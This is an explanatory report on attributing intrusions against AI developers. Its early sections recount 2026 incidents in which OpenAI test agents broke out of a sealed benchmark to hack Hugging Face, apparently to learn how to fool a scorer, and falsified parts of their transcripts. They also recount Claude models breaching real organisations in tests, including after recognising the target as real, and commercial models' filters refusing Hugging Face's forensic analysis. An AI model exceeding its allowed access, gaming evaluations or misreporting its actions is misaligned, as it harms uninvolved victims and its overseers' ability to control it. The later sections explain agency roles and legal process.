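Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 28 July. The security writer Bruce Schneier printed long extracts from it in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). In these extracts, the company reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and sorts them into some 6,280 clusters (here, groups of related actions within the one intrusion). The evidence came largely from the agent's own logs, which Hugging Face retrieved from the borrowed machine on Modal while fighting off the intrusion. It matched these logs against its own and decrypted most of the code the agent had sent.

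Hugging Face inferred from this that the agent was trying to cheat on ExploitGym by stealing the solutions, which the agent thought Hugging Face might host. The customer content that the agent opened supports this reading, since it consisted of five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, another security benchmark. Some of the recovered actions were also submissions to an evaluation. An ordinary thief has little use for benchmark answers, so these clues suggest that somebody running a benchmark was behind the intrusion, but they don't point to OpenAI in particular.

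It is hard to know how much of this Hugging Face had worked out before 20 July. The *Anatomy* appeared a week after OpenAI's admission, and OpenAI contributed to it. The disclosure of 16 July mentions the research-style harness and unauthorised access to "internal datasets", but not a benchmark or a motive. Relevant clues in a log are much easier to find when an investigator already knows the answer, so the *Anatomy* probably makes the evidence look clearer than it was at the time.

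The two companies' first public accounts of the break-in differed so much that they seemed to describe separate incidents. OpenAI reported stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face had described a malicious dataset that made its servers run the intruder's code. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* called the two attack paths materially different. OpenAI's technical report reconciles them by explaining that the models used exposed user credentials to upload the malicious datasets. Honest accounts can differ like this when each company has seen a different part of an intrusion, so an investigator who required them to agree at the outset might have rejected a correct match.

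### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face needed AI to read the logs because nobody could have reconstructed the sequence of the agent's actions by hand in a reasonable time. According to extracts collected in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the successful actions were buried among thousands of failures.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. It used the model to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys, and reported that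 this took hours instead of the usual days.

Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials and the attack logs inside Hugging Face. This mattered more than it could have known, because a victim that sends its logs to a commercial AI developer may be sending them to the company operating the intruder. Hugging Face did not name the providers whose models had refused.

The evidence was also hard to interpret. Rob T. Lee, in an article for the security training company SANS, describes logs full of the agents' monologues and of benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell this code from real rootkits. Lee co-wrote a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team reviewed, and he warns readers to discount his enthusiasm for it. The monologues and benchmark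 code could waste as much of an investigator's time as a false flag, though the agents were not trying to mislead anyone with them.

OpenAI would probably have identified the attack even if Hugging Face had not turned to an open-weight model, although The Record raised the possibility that it might never have done so. OpenAI's alert came from its own network, it would have found Hugging Face's credentials in the storage account in any case, and Hugging Face's disclosure was already public. But without its log analysis, Hugging Face might not have been able to confirm the match on the same day, and if the operator had been less willing to come forward, that analysis would have been nearly all the evidence. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models with fewer restrictions.

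### What the authorities did

Little is public about law enforcement's role. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to "law enforcement agencies" without naming them. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment. When OpenAI came forward, The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

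The published accounts do not show whether any agency opened a criminal investigation, sent a demand to Organization 1 or Modal, or had relevant intelligence. OpenAI credits its outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and the maker of Artifactory with help in its response, and mentions no police force or intelligence service. On this evidence, OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker by themselves. An agency may have done useful work in secret, but it had only a week between the end of the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery, which is little time for a series of legal demands. Official inquiries followed, including one by Alabama's attorney general that Kanchwala described in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, but they concerned OpenAI's conduct because its models were already publicly known to be responsible.

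Once investigators know who the attacker is, they can also look for its earlier activity. In September, The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reported that independent investigators had traced earlier probing of Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, which had taken over two user accounts and sent malformed files to the platform. OpenAI had disclosed that agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, though it found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion.

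### Anthropic's three intrusions

After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic re-examined its own tests, this time starting with a known intruder and looking for unknown victims. On 23 July it began to review 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

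Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

| Model | How it reached a real organisation | What it obtained | What it made of signs that the target was real |
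|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company shared its name with a real website | Credentials and several hundred rows of production data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran | A security company's credentials, and access to more of its systems | Considered the possibility early on, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation |
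| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one | Access to one company's internet-facing application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one intrusion had gone without public explanation for about three months.

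The security company would have had a particularly hard time finding out who was responsible. Mythos 5 had uploaded the package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, from an account it had opened with a free email address. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but the company's automatic scanner, which checks new packages for malware, had happened to install it. An analyst studying the break-in would have found a disposable account, common techniques and a security company as the victim. The analyst might have suspected a criminal with a grudge or a rival looking for secrets, although Mythos 5 did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package.

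The choice of victim is usually one of the better clues to who was behind an intrusion, but it was less useful here because nobody chose the victim. The same is true of the first incident, where the victim's only connection to the attack was its name.

Anthropic had almost none of these difficulties, because the transcripts recorded what Claude did and the reasoning it wrote down as it went. But Anthropic checked them only because a different company had just had to admit something similar. Anthropic also chose the 141,006 runs itself. It says it is discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Other developers may have transcripts of intrusions that nobody has looked for yet.

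### When no human chose the target

Investigators normally assume that somebody decided to attack the victim. As far as the evidence shows, nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, so "who did it?" has at least three answers: the models that carried out the intrusion, the company running them, and the person or company the law holds responsible, if any.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part in the attack, although Hugging Face described "an agent". Those 700 were among roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had been exchanging messages and files. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion and GPT-5.6 Sol a smaller part, with many copies of each working at once. Two of the investigators came from METR and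 the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and had access to more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published.

Wijk and colleagues disagreed with Hugging Face about the motive. The agents already had a way to produce the text they needed to submit, but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI gives a similar explanation. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI adds that the scorer did not check the method, and calls the affair "a failed metagame". The paper treats the attribution as settled but the motive as contested.

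The disagreement shows what each kind of evidence can do. Hugging Face had the agents' commands and the files they took, and these fit a theft of answers reasonably well. The transcripts contained the agents' written reasoning, which a victim would almost never see. This evidence changed the explanation for the intrusion but not the conclusion about who was responsible. The transcripts were not fully reliable, because the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those that the investigators assessed.

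#### What the law asks

Identifying the operator is only the first step for the police. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to get into another organisation's systems would be committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. OpenAI's models did this, but they are not people, and liability under the statute depends on intent.

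*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats as an open question whether a company could be liable when the "actor" is an autonomous agent. Most ordinary American criminal laws require that the accused acted "knowingly", which, as Just Security explains, means that they knew the facts that made their conduct criminal, even if they didn't know the law. A company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, according to an analysis published by Mondaq. Prosecutors would therefore need to find someone at OpenAI who knew that the models were breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI's account suggests that its staff linked the models to the intrusion a week after it had ended.

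Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised their actions as out of bounds and unethical. So the agents are the only participants who seem to have known about the break-in while it was happening, and a court cannot try them.

Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI, and how this differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread far faster than he had expected and disabled thousands of computers. An appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to gain access without permission, but not that he meant to do any damage. The harm was unintended in both cases, but the cases differ on access, because Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, while OpenAI's staff told their models to attack targets inside a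 test they believed was sealed. The current statute covers reckless damage, but only if the access was intentional.

In easier cases, courts can hold a company responsible for what its agent does. Wu (2026) describes a March 2026 order under the same statute that barred the AI company Perplexity from using its browser agent to shop on Amazon for customers. Perplexity had built the agent to visit sites like Amazon's, so the federal district court did not have to ask whether anyone had meant it to go there.

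British law has a similar difficulty. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence only if they intend to gain access and know that the access is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the legislation, because it is unclear whether, and when, it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm.

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed OpenAI had acted without malice. That makes a lawsuit between the two less likely, but prosecutors do not need the victim's agreement to bring charges. A victim who did want to sue would probably allege negligence, which does not require intent. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, the victim would have to show that the developer failed to take precautions against harm it could have foreseen, and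 each new incident of this kind makes the next one easier to foresee.

Investigators would then need evidence of what the staff knew, because the storage account and the server name establish only whose models they were. OpenAI's technical report contains some of this evidence. On 26 May one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After agents had taken control of an internal system, OpenAI added restrictions and resumed its security tests on 7 July, a day before the relevant events began. OpenAI says that the managers responsible for detecting incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' communications at the time.

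A victim's lawyer might argue from these dates that OpenAI had enough warning. OpenAI could reply that it had fixed the flaws it knew about and that its models then found new ones. To decide, a court would want the alerts and staff's internal messages from that time, all of which belong to OpenAI.

Accidents of this kind may also give deliberate attackers an excuse. Schneier imagined the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model and expected an international crisis. The company might say that its agents had escaped from a test. That might be true, or the company might have set them a task whose easiest solution was on an American competitor's servers. The traces on the victim's systems could look the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, investigators would need records of the instructions people gave the agents and of what those people did once they found out about the intrusion,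 and a foreign company could refuse to hand these over.

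## What can each agency do, and what happens after a company calls?

A week after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face learned who was behind it because the company running the intruder came forward. Most intruders won't identify themselves, so the victim has to decide whom to call. In the United States, victims mainly choose between the FBI, which investigates the attacker, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps the victim recover. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, usually gets involved later.

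### Who does what in the United States

This division of labour dates from July 2016, when President Obama issued the *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination*, usually called PPD-41. It gives federal agencies three jobs to do at the same time. "Threat response" is the investigation: collecting evidence at the victim's site, linking related incidents, finding other victims and "providing attribution". "Asset response" is technical help for the victim. "Intelligence support" means combining what the agencies know about the threat and identifying what they don't. CISA compares the first two to the jobs of police and firefighters after an arson.

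The directive also names a lead agency for each job in a significant incident, meaning one likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security or the economy. The FBI leads the investigation. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, leads the effort to help the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) leads on intelligence.

The FBI can investigate the same intrusion as both a crime and espionage, so its agents can start work before they know whether the intruder is a gang or a foreign intelligence service. Its September 2026 cyber strategy describes the FBI as the only member of the intelligence community with broad authority over both criminal and national security threats at home. The FBI also runs a joint task force in which more than 30 agencies share data and try to avoid interfering with each other's work.

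CISA can't arrest or charge anyone. Congress gave it subpoena power in 2021, but only to find out from internet providers who owns a vulnerable system so that it can warn the owner. CISA helps an investigation mainly because it hears from many victims and can compare their indicators.

The NSA collects intelligence on foreign targets but has no power to search an American company or seize its records. The CIA recruits human sources abroad.

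PPD-41 still appears to govern all this. The FBI's 2026 strategy cites it as the basis for the bureau's lead role. DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported that the White House planned to re-examine the directive, but no replacement is publicly known.

The directive still assigns intelligence support to ODNI's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which ODNI decided in August 2025 to close. ODNI argued that parts of the National Intelligence Council already did similar monitoring. Current and former officials told Defense One (2025) that the center was critical for sharing cyber information within the US government and with other governments. According to The Cipher Brief, a commission set up by Congress had wanted the center written into law, partly because it provided the coordination needed for "rapid and accurate attribution".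 Congress never did this, so lawmakers had fewer ways to change the plan to close it.

ODNI may be right that some of the work overlapped. But getting several agencies to combine what they know about one intrusion is a different job from monitoring a threat, and PPD-41 doesn't assign it to anyone else.

### Who does what in the United Kingdom

In Britain, the same organisation helps victims and collects foreign intelligence. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. It advises victims of serious attacks and assesses who was behind them. An NCSC analyst reading a victim's logs has colleagues who may have intercepted the intruder's messages, whereas CISA would have to ask another agency. The drawback is that a company must give its logs to part of an intelligence service to get the NCSC's help with them.

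The NCSC can't force a company to hand over anything, and it doesn't make arrests. The National Crime Agency (NCA) investigates serious cybercrime, and regional and local police take smaller cases. MI5, the domestic security service, may join the investigation if the intruder seems to be working for a foreign state.

Since 2018 the NCSC and the police have sorted incidents into six categories, which help determine who leads the response. Category 1 is a national emergency and category 6 is a local matter for the police. A serious attack on a large organisation normally falls into category 3, where the NCSC usually leads and works with the NCA as needed. The theft of a large AI developer's training code would probably fall into category 3 or a more serious one. A private security firm would still do much of the hands-on work, and the NCSC keeps a list of firms whose work it has checked.

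Companies often worry that calling for help will lead to a fine. The NCSC is not a regulator. In September 2023 it signed a memorandum with the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law. The NCSC agreed not to pass the commissioner information from a company it is helping with an incident unless the company consents. The commissioner agreed to consider lower penalties for companies that engage with the NCSC.

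Under this promise, a developer can show the NCSC an embarrassing log without also showing it to the commissioner, who could fine the company. The promise doesn't cover what the NCSC tells the police, and a company that must report a breach to the commissioner still has to do so itself.

### From the first call to the hosting company

Suppose the invented developer is American and its security staff decide on Monday morning to report the weekend's theft. Barnes & Thornburg, a US law firm, advises companies to file a complaint on the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center website, then take the complaint number to the local FBI field office. A developer that already knows an agent there would probably phone first. If it calls CISA instead, the FBI should still hear about the theft, because under PPD-41 the first agency to learn of an incident must quickly notify the others.

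The developer's lawyers may want to know what reporting would involve before they name their client. According to Barnes & Thornburg, FBI officials have in some cases offered to accept anonymised information. That could be enough to find out whether the FBI already has the Rotterdam server's address on file, but agents can't examine the logs of a company they can't identify.

#### Triage

The agencies first need to know whether the intruder still has access, what is missing and which records are about to be lost. Under PPD-41, agencies decide how much effort to put in by weighing the risk to the victim, national security and the wider economy. The theft of a shop's stock records would not justify much effort on that basis, even if it ran to forty gigabytes, but the theft of training code from a leading AI developer might, particularly as the FBI's strategy includes the theft of advanced technology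 by foreign services among the crimes the bureau investigates.

For a major case, the FBI can send its Cyber Action Team, which includes agents, computer scientists and intelligence analysts. According to the strategy, the bureau can deploy specialists within hours of a significant incident. Most cases stay with the field office, and the developer's own security firm often knows the network better than anyone the FBI sends.

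#### Getting the developer's evidence

The FBI can get the logs most quickly if the developer consents. The developer can hand over the weekend's records, the file-moving program and a copy of the engineer's disk on the same day, and it can leave out systems that the intruder never reached. If it refuses, prosecutors can demand records with a grand jury subpoena or ask a judge for a search warrant.

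The FBI says that it "pursues the actor, not the victim" and that it collects only information about the crime. These promises are useful to hold an agent to, but they are policy and do not legally limit what prosecutors may demand.

Customer data is harder to share, even when the developer wants to help. American law restricts what customer content a company can volunteer if it provides communications or storage services to the public. If the intruder's traces are mixed with customers' conversations with a model, investigators may need a warrant to get those conversations. Other laws protect companies that share technical information about threats.

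#### Demands to everyone else

The records investigators need most urgently are held by other companies. A hosting firm that rents machines by the hour may wipe a disk as soon as the customer stops paying. Investigators therefore start with a preservation request, which makes a provider keep the records it has but doesn't let investigators read them. They then need a separate legal demand for each kind of record, with stronger justification for more private records.

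| What the FBI wants from a US provider | Legal tool | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A freeze on existing records | Preservation request, lasting 90 days and renewable for 90 more | Nothing yet, but a legal demand should follow |
| The customer's name, login addresses and payment details | Subpoena | That the records are relevant to the investigation |
| Other account records, apart from the content of messages and files | Court order | Specific facts that give reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant and material |
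| Emails and stored files | Search warrant | Probable cause to believe they contain evidence of a crime |

The FBI can also subpoena payment firms and the registrars that sell domain names. Each answer may only lead to another company. An intruder who rents a server under a false name still has to pay for it, and the payment firm may have kept login IP addresses that the hosting company never had.

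Most of these tools can't reach the Rotterdam server. Unless the hosting company also does business in the United States, the FBI has to go through the Dutch authorities. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, whose members staff contact points around the clock for urgent requests. The Dutch police could get the records preserved within days, but the formal request for a copy can take months.

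British investigators have comparable powers. They can get records about an account through an authorisation, usually from an independent body, and can ask a judge for an order to produce stored material. Since October 2022, an agreement between Britain and the United States has also let investigators in each country send some orders in serious cases directly to providers in the other, but it doesn't help with a server in the Netherlands.

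This is how investigators would obtain the payment record that, in the earlier calculation, raised the probability that group A was responsible from 75% to 98%. The developer might wait until the following spring for that extra certainty, and would never get it if the hosting company deleted the record before the Dutch police called.

### Watching the intruder

If the intruder is still inside the network, investigators may want to watch. Intercepting communications as they happen normally requires a court order in the United States, but 18 U.S.C. 2511(2)(i) makes an exception for computer trespassers. Government agents can intercept an intruder's traffic without a court order if all of the following are true:

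- the owner or operator of the computer authorises it;
- the agents are lawfully engaged in an investigation;
- they have reasonable grounds to believe that the traffic will be relevant to it;
- they intercept only communications to or from the intruder.

The last condition can be hard to meet on a busy network, because the agents have to separate the intruder's traffic from everyone else's. This is easier if the intruder works through one stolen account or from one server.

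The definition of a trespasser also matters to an AI developer because it excludes anyone the owner knows to have a contract for access to any part of the computer. A stranger who uses an engineer's password is a trespasser, but the engineer probably isn't, even when stealing files. A customer who pays for access to a model and uses it for distillation probably isn't one either. In these cases, a company can still monitor its own systems to protect itself, but the FBI would usually need a court order or some other legal basis to intercept communications.

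In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes it a crime to intercept communications without lawful authority, but exempts a person who controls a private network and anyone acting with that person's consent.

Watching the intruder live may reveal far more than old logs. The commands would still appear to come from Rotterdam, but a careless intruder might check a personal email account through the same connection, or copy the stolen code to a server that investigators can trace. To allow this, the developer has to leave the intruder connected. It might accept that risk on a machine holding decoy files, but accepting it anywhere near its model weights would be reckless. Its staff may also want the intruder out long before the investigators do.

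### Comparing the traces with secret intelligence

While the legal demands are pending, analysts can search the government's existing files for the server's address, the file-moving program and the payment account. The FBI has its own case files, and other agencies can check intercepted messages and reports from human sources. The FBI says attribution is strongest when the bureau combines its own evidence with information from the intelligence community, allied services, private companies and victims.

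A match can shed light on the intrusion or on intelligence the agency already holds. The payment account might already appear in intelligence about group A, which would identify the operator. Or the developer's file-moving program might help the agency understand an intercepted message in which two people discuss "the Rotterdam job" without naming the victim. This is one reason an agency may want the logs even when it has little to offer in return.

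If the search finds nothing, investigators can't conclude much, because the group may be new or no agency may have managed to watch it.

The developer will probably learn much less than the investigators do. It will most likely receive a list of addresses and file hashes to look for. The FBI wants to automate the sharing of these indicators, and its strategy aims to cut the delay from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. Learning who sponsored the intrusion takes longer, and if the answer rests on classified intelligence, only staff with a clearance can hear it.

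The criminal case can also require secrecy, because federal rules forbid prosecutors and agents from disclosing what happens before a grand jury. Even if the payment record is unclassified, the FBI may not be free to show it to the developer, depending on how it was obtained and what it would reveal. The FBI might say only that the developer should treat the intruder as a state group, and the developer would have to take that on trust.

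### When the agency calls first

Sometimes the victim learns of an intrusion from the government. Investigators who seize or monitor a group's server may find files from companies that have noticed nothing wrong. In its strategy, the FBI commits to warning organisations when an intruder has breached them or is about to, and says it often reaches them before they know there is a problem. In Britain, companies can register their IP addresses and domain names with the NCSC's free Early Warning service, and the NCSC alerts them if any appear in its threat data.

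Such a call reverses the usual order of attribution. The agency may already know who carried out the intrusion, and even who sponsored it, but not what the intruder did inside the network. The company has to find that out, often from a clue as small as the fact that one of its machines contacted a particular outside address on a certain date. The agency may refuse to explain how it knows, because doing so could expose a source.

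The company also has to believe the caller. In September 2015 an FBI agent telephoned the Democratic National Committee (DNC) to warn that a Russian group had broken into at least one of its computers. According to a later New York Times account, the call went to a technical support contractor who wasn't sure the caller was from the FBI. The contractor made a brief search and did not return several later calls. The FBI had identified the right group from the start, but that made almost no difference for about seven months, until the DNC brought in a security firm in the spring of 2016. A developer can easily avoid this failure by giving the local FBI field office the name and number of someone who can act on a warning.

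### Google and the NSA, 2010

Google's response to a 2009 intrusion is the best-known early case of an American technology company turning to the NSA, and one of the least documented. Google detected the intrusion, which had taken some of its intellectual property, in mid-December. On 12 January 2010 it announced the attack, traced it to China and reported that at least 20 other large companies had been targets. The security firm McAfee called the operation "Aurora", after a folder name it found in the malware.

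Google had learned a lot on its own. The New York Times reported that Google's engineers got into a computer in Taiwan that they suspected was the source of the attack, and found signs there of attacks on at least 33 other companies. This let Google compare victims, which usually only a government or a large security firm can do. Breaking in was also legally risky, because accessing someone else's computer without permission can be a crime even when it is being used to attack you.

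The Washington Post reported on 4 February 2010 that Google and the NSA were completing an agreement for the agency to help analyse the attack. The stated purpose was to improve Google's defences, and the NSA would not see users' searches or emails. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked for the records, the NSA refused to confirm or deny any relationship with Google. A federal appeal court upheld the refusal in May 2012.

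So it is hard to credit the NSA with identifying the attackers, because Google had publicly pointed to China more than three weeks before the reported agreement, and what the NSA added, if anything, is still secret. The most specific public claim about the sponsor came from a US embassy cable, leaked later in 2010, in which a contact in Beijing said that members of China's top leadership had directed the intrusion. A single unnamed contact is weak evidence, but a company could not have found it by examining its own servers.

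### FireEye and SolarWinds, 2020

The SolarWinds investigation is much better documented, and it followed PPD-41 fairly closely. In late 2020 the American security firm FireEye noticed that someone had registered a new phone to an employee's account. Its staff asked the employee, who knew nothing about it. On 8 December FireEye announced that a highly capable state attacker had stolen the tools FireEye used to test clients' defences, and that the company was working with the FBI.

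FireEye then found that the intruders had got in through a back door they had hidden in an update to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. FireEye published this on 13 December, along with indicators that other victims could search for. About 18,000 organisations had received the update, but the intruders exploited far fewer of them. FireEye gave the intruders a temporary label, UNC2452, and did not name a country.

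The same day, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected software. By 16 December the FBI, CISA and ODNI had formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, the body that PPD-41 provides for managing a significant incident. On 5 January 2021 the group, with support from the NSA, judged that the attacker was "likely Russian in origin". On 15 April the White House and the British government formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

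FireEye took days to find the method and publish the traces, and the government took about four months to name the sponsor. The intelligence agencies may have reached their conclusion sooner, since the announcement came with sanctions and much of the time may have gone into deciding on a response.

The government had also missed the intrusion on its own networks. The White House later counted nine federal agencies among the victims. The discovery began when a private company became suspicious about a phone. General Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, told senators in March 2021 that foreign hackers were exploiting a gap by working from servers inside the United States, where the NSA cannot lawfully watch them. The FBI can watch them with a court order, but an intruder may have moved to another server by the time it gets one.

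An AI developer would be unwise to expect the same speed, because FireEye investigated intrusions for a living and its own staff could take apart SolarWinds' software. The case is more encouraging about sharing indicators. Once other organisations could search for them, investigators had many victims to compare, and the choice of targets looked much more like espionage than crime.

### What the 2026 orders asked for

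Google and FireEye had no programme designed for companies like them. In June 2026 President Trump signed two documents that took steps towards creating one for AI developers.

The first was the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days, with voluntary help from industry, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes that this resembles an earlier proposal for a center where AI companies and others would share information about threats. But the order's clearinghouse deals with flaws. Knowing about a flaw can help a developer work out how an intruder got in, though it does little to identify the intruder.

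The order also created a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA decides which models are capable enough to qualify. This scheme isn't for investigating intrusions either, but it could mean a developer's security staff already know someone at the NSA when they need help.

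Only one section concerns culprits, and it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It doesn't create a new offence, so it doesn't resolve the problem of intent in the Hugging Face case. It also doesn't prioritize prosecuting people who steal from an AI developer by ordinary means.

The second document goes further. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. They were to work through the NSA's AI Security Center, and the deadline fell on 3 October. The partnerships may include:

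- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint exercises in which experts attack an AI system to find its weaknesses;
- help with vetting staff;
- joint security research;
- better physical and digital protection for data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

The word "may" means officials could meet the deadline without offering all of these. Threat intelligence would help most with attribution, though help with vetting could also matter if an employee helped the intruder. The same memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, so one office could be working with a developer while another is ending its contract.

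The memorandum doesn't mention attribution or require anyone to investigate a theft from a developer. It defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in its published instructions. The definition may be meant for a classified annex, which the memorandum said would follow within 90 days.

Another section requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technology that threatens the United States. This could help identify a sponsor. If a foreign laboratory suddenly begins using an unpublished training method, an agency already watching it may notice. The agency would still need evidence that the laboratory had stolen the method rather than discovered it.

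### What is known to have happened since

In September 2024, well before these orders, the head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center told The Washington Times (2024) that the center was forming a small number of partnerships with leading AI companies to share what it knew about state attackers. NSPM-11 therefore expands existing work, and any help a developer receives now may not be a result of the memorandum.

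In August 2026 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, confirmed that "a lot of conversations" were under way with the companies building the most advanced models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that Kosiba did not name the companies and that his remarks did not establish that the early-access scheme was fully working. He spoke mostly about the NSA wanting access to the developers' models.

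The AI Security Center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. It is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and aims to defend American AI by working with industry and using threat intelligence (NSA, *Super Intelligence Security Center*). In October, it joined CISA and other bodies in publishing advice on preparing for and managing incidents that involve AI (NSA, 2026). This advice is general and does not tell a particular developer who broke in.

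The center's position inside the NSA is uncertain. In *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, Matishak (2026) reported in September that the agency was replacing its directorates with centers for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. It was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and officials expected the speed of the change to "break things". A developer that has built a relationship with one office may have to start again with another.

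CISA has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. It still had only an acting head in November 2026, when that official sent senior staff a memo of new priorities (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). The cuts first reduce help with recovery, which a large AI developer can buy from a private firm. They affect attribution less directly, through smaller victims, who are most likely to depend on CISA. If fewer of them get help, fewer of their indicators reach the agencies that could match them with indicators from an intrusion at an AI developer.

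The White House was also losing its main coordinator on the subject, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office had a role in most of the June order's cyber tasks. As of 19 November, he was leaving the government after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to Geller (2026), in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government*.

By then President Trump had announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. On 4 October he put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, at its head, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its other leader. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Because it is to consult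 so widely, it looks more like a policy forum than a team that would work on an intrusion. Developers do have a reason to raise an intrusion there, because Clayton also leads ODNI, which is still the lead agency for intelligence support under PPD-41.

The FBI's role has changed the least. Starks (2026), in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, found that the bureau's new strategy largely describes what it was already doing, with more emphasis on victims. The FBI also plans to use AI, under human review, to map attackers' servers and support attribution.

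On 30 November the FBI began a 90-day campaign called Countershift, with expertise from CISA and the NSA. It is meant to help organisations of any size defend themselves and reach the bureau's cyber teams faster after an attack. Caputo (2026), in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*, notes that most businesses deal with their local field office only after an attack. A developer can use the campaign, which runs until 1 March, to meet its local agents before it needs them, and can still call them after the campaign ends.

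## How does secret intelligence reach a company whose staff are not cleared?

Intelligence agencies classify much of what they know about hacking groups because the content of a report can reveal how they learned it. Suppose an agency intercepts a message in which a member of group A complains that the group's server in Rotterdam keeps running out of disk space. Many companies would like to know that the group uses that server. But if the agency publishes the server's address, the group will wonder how anyone found out, and if it has mentioned the server on only one chat channel, it will stop using that channel.

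In January 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, had broken into the network of the Russian group APT29 in 2014, taken control of a security camera in the corridor outside the hackers' office, and compared the people who walked in with known Russian spies. Investigators rarely get better evidence of who is behind an intrusion, but they lose it once the hackers learn that someone is watching. According to the newspaper, the Dutch were angry when American officials told reporters that an ally had supplied such access, and became more cautious about sharing intelligence.

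### Who may read a classified report

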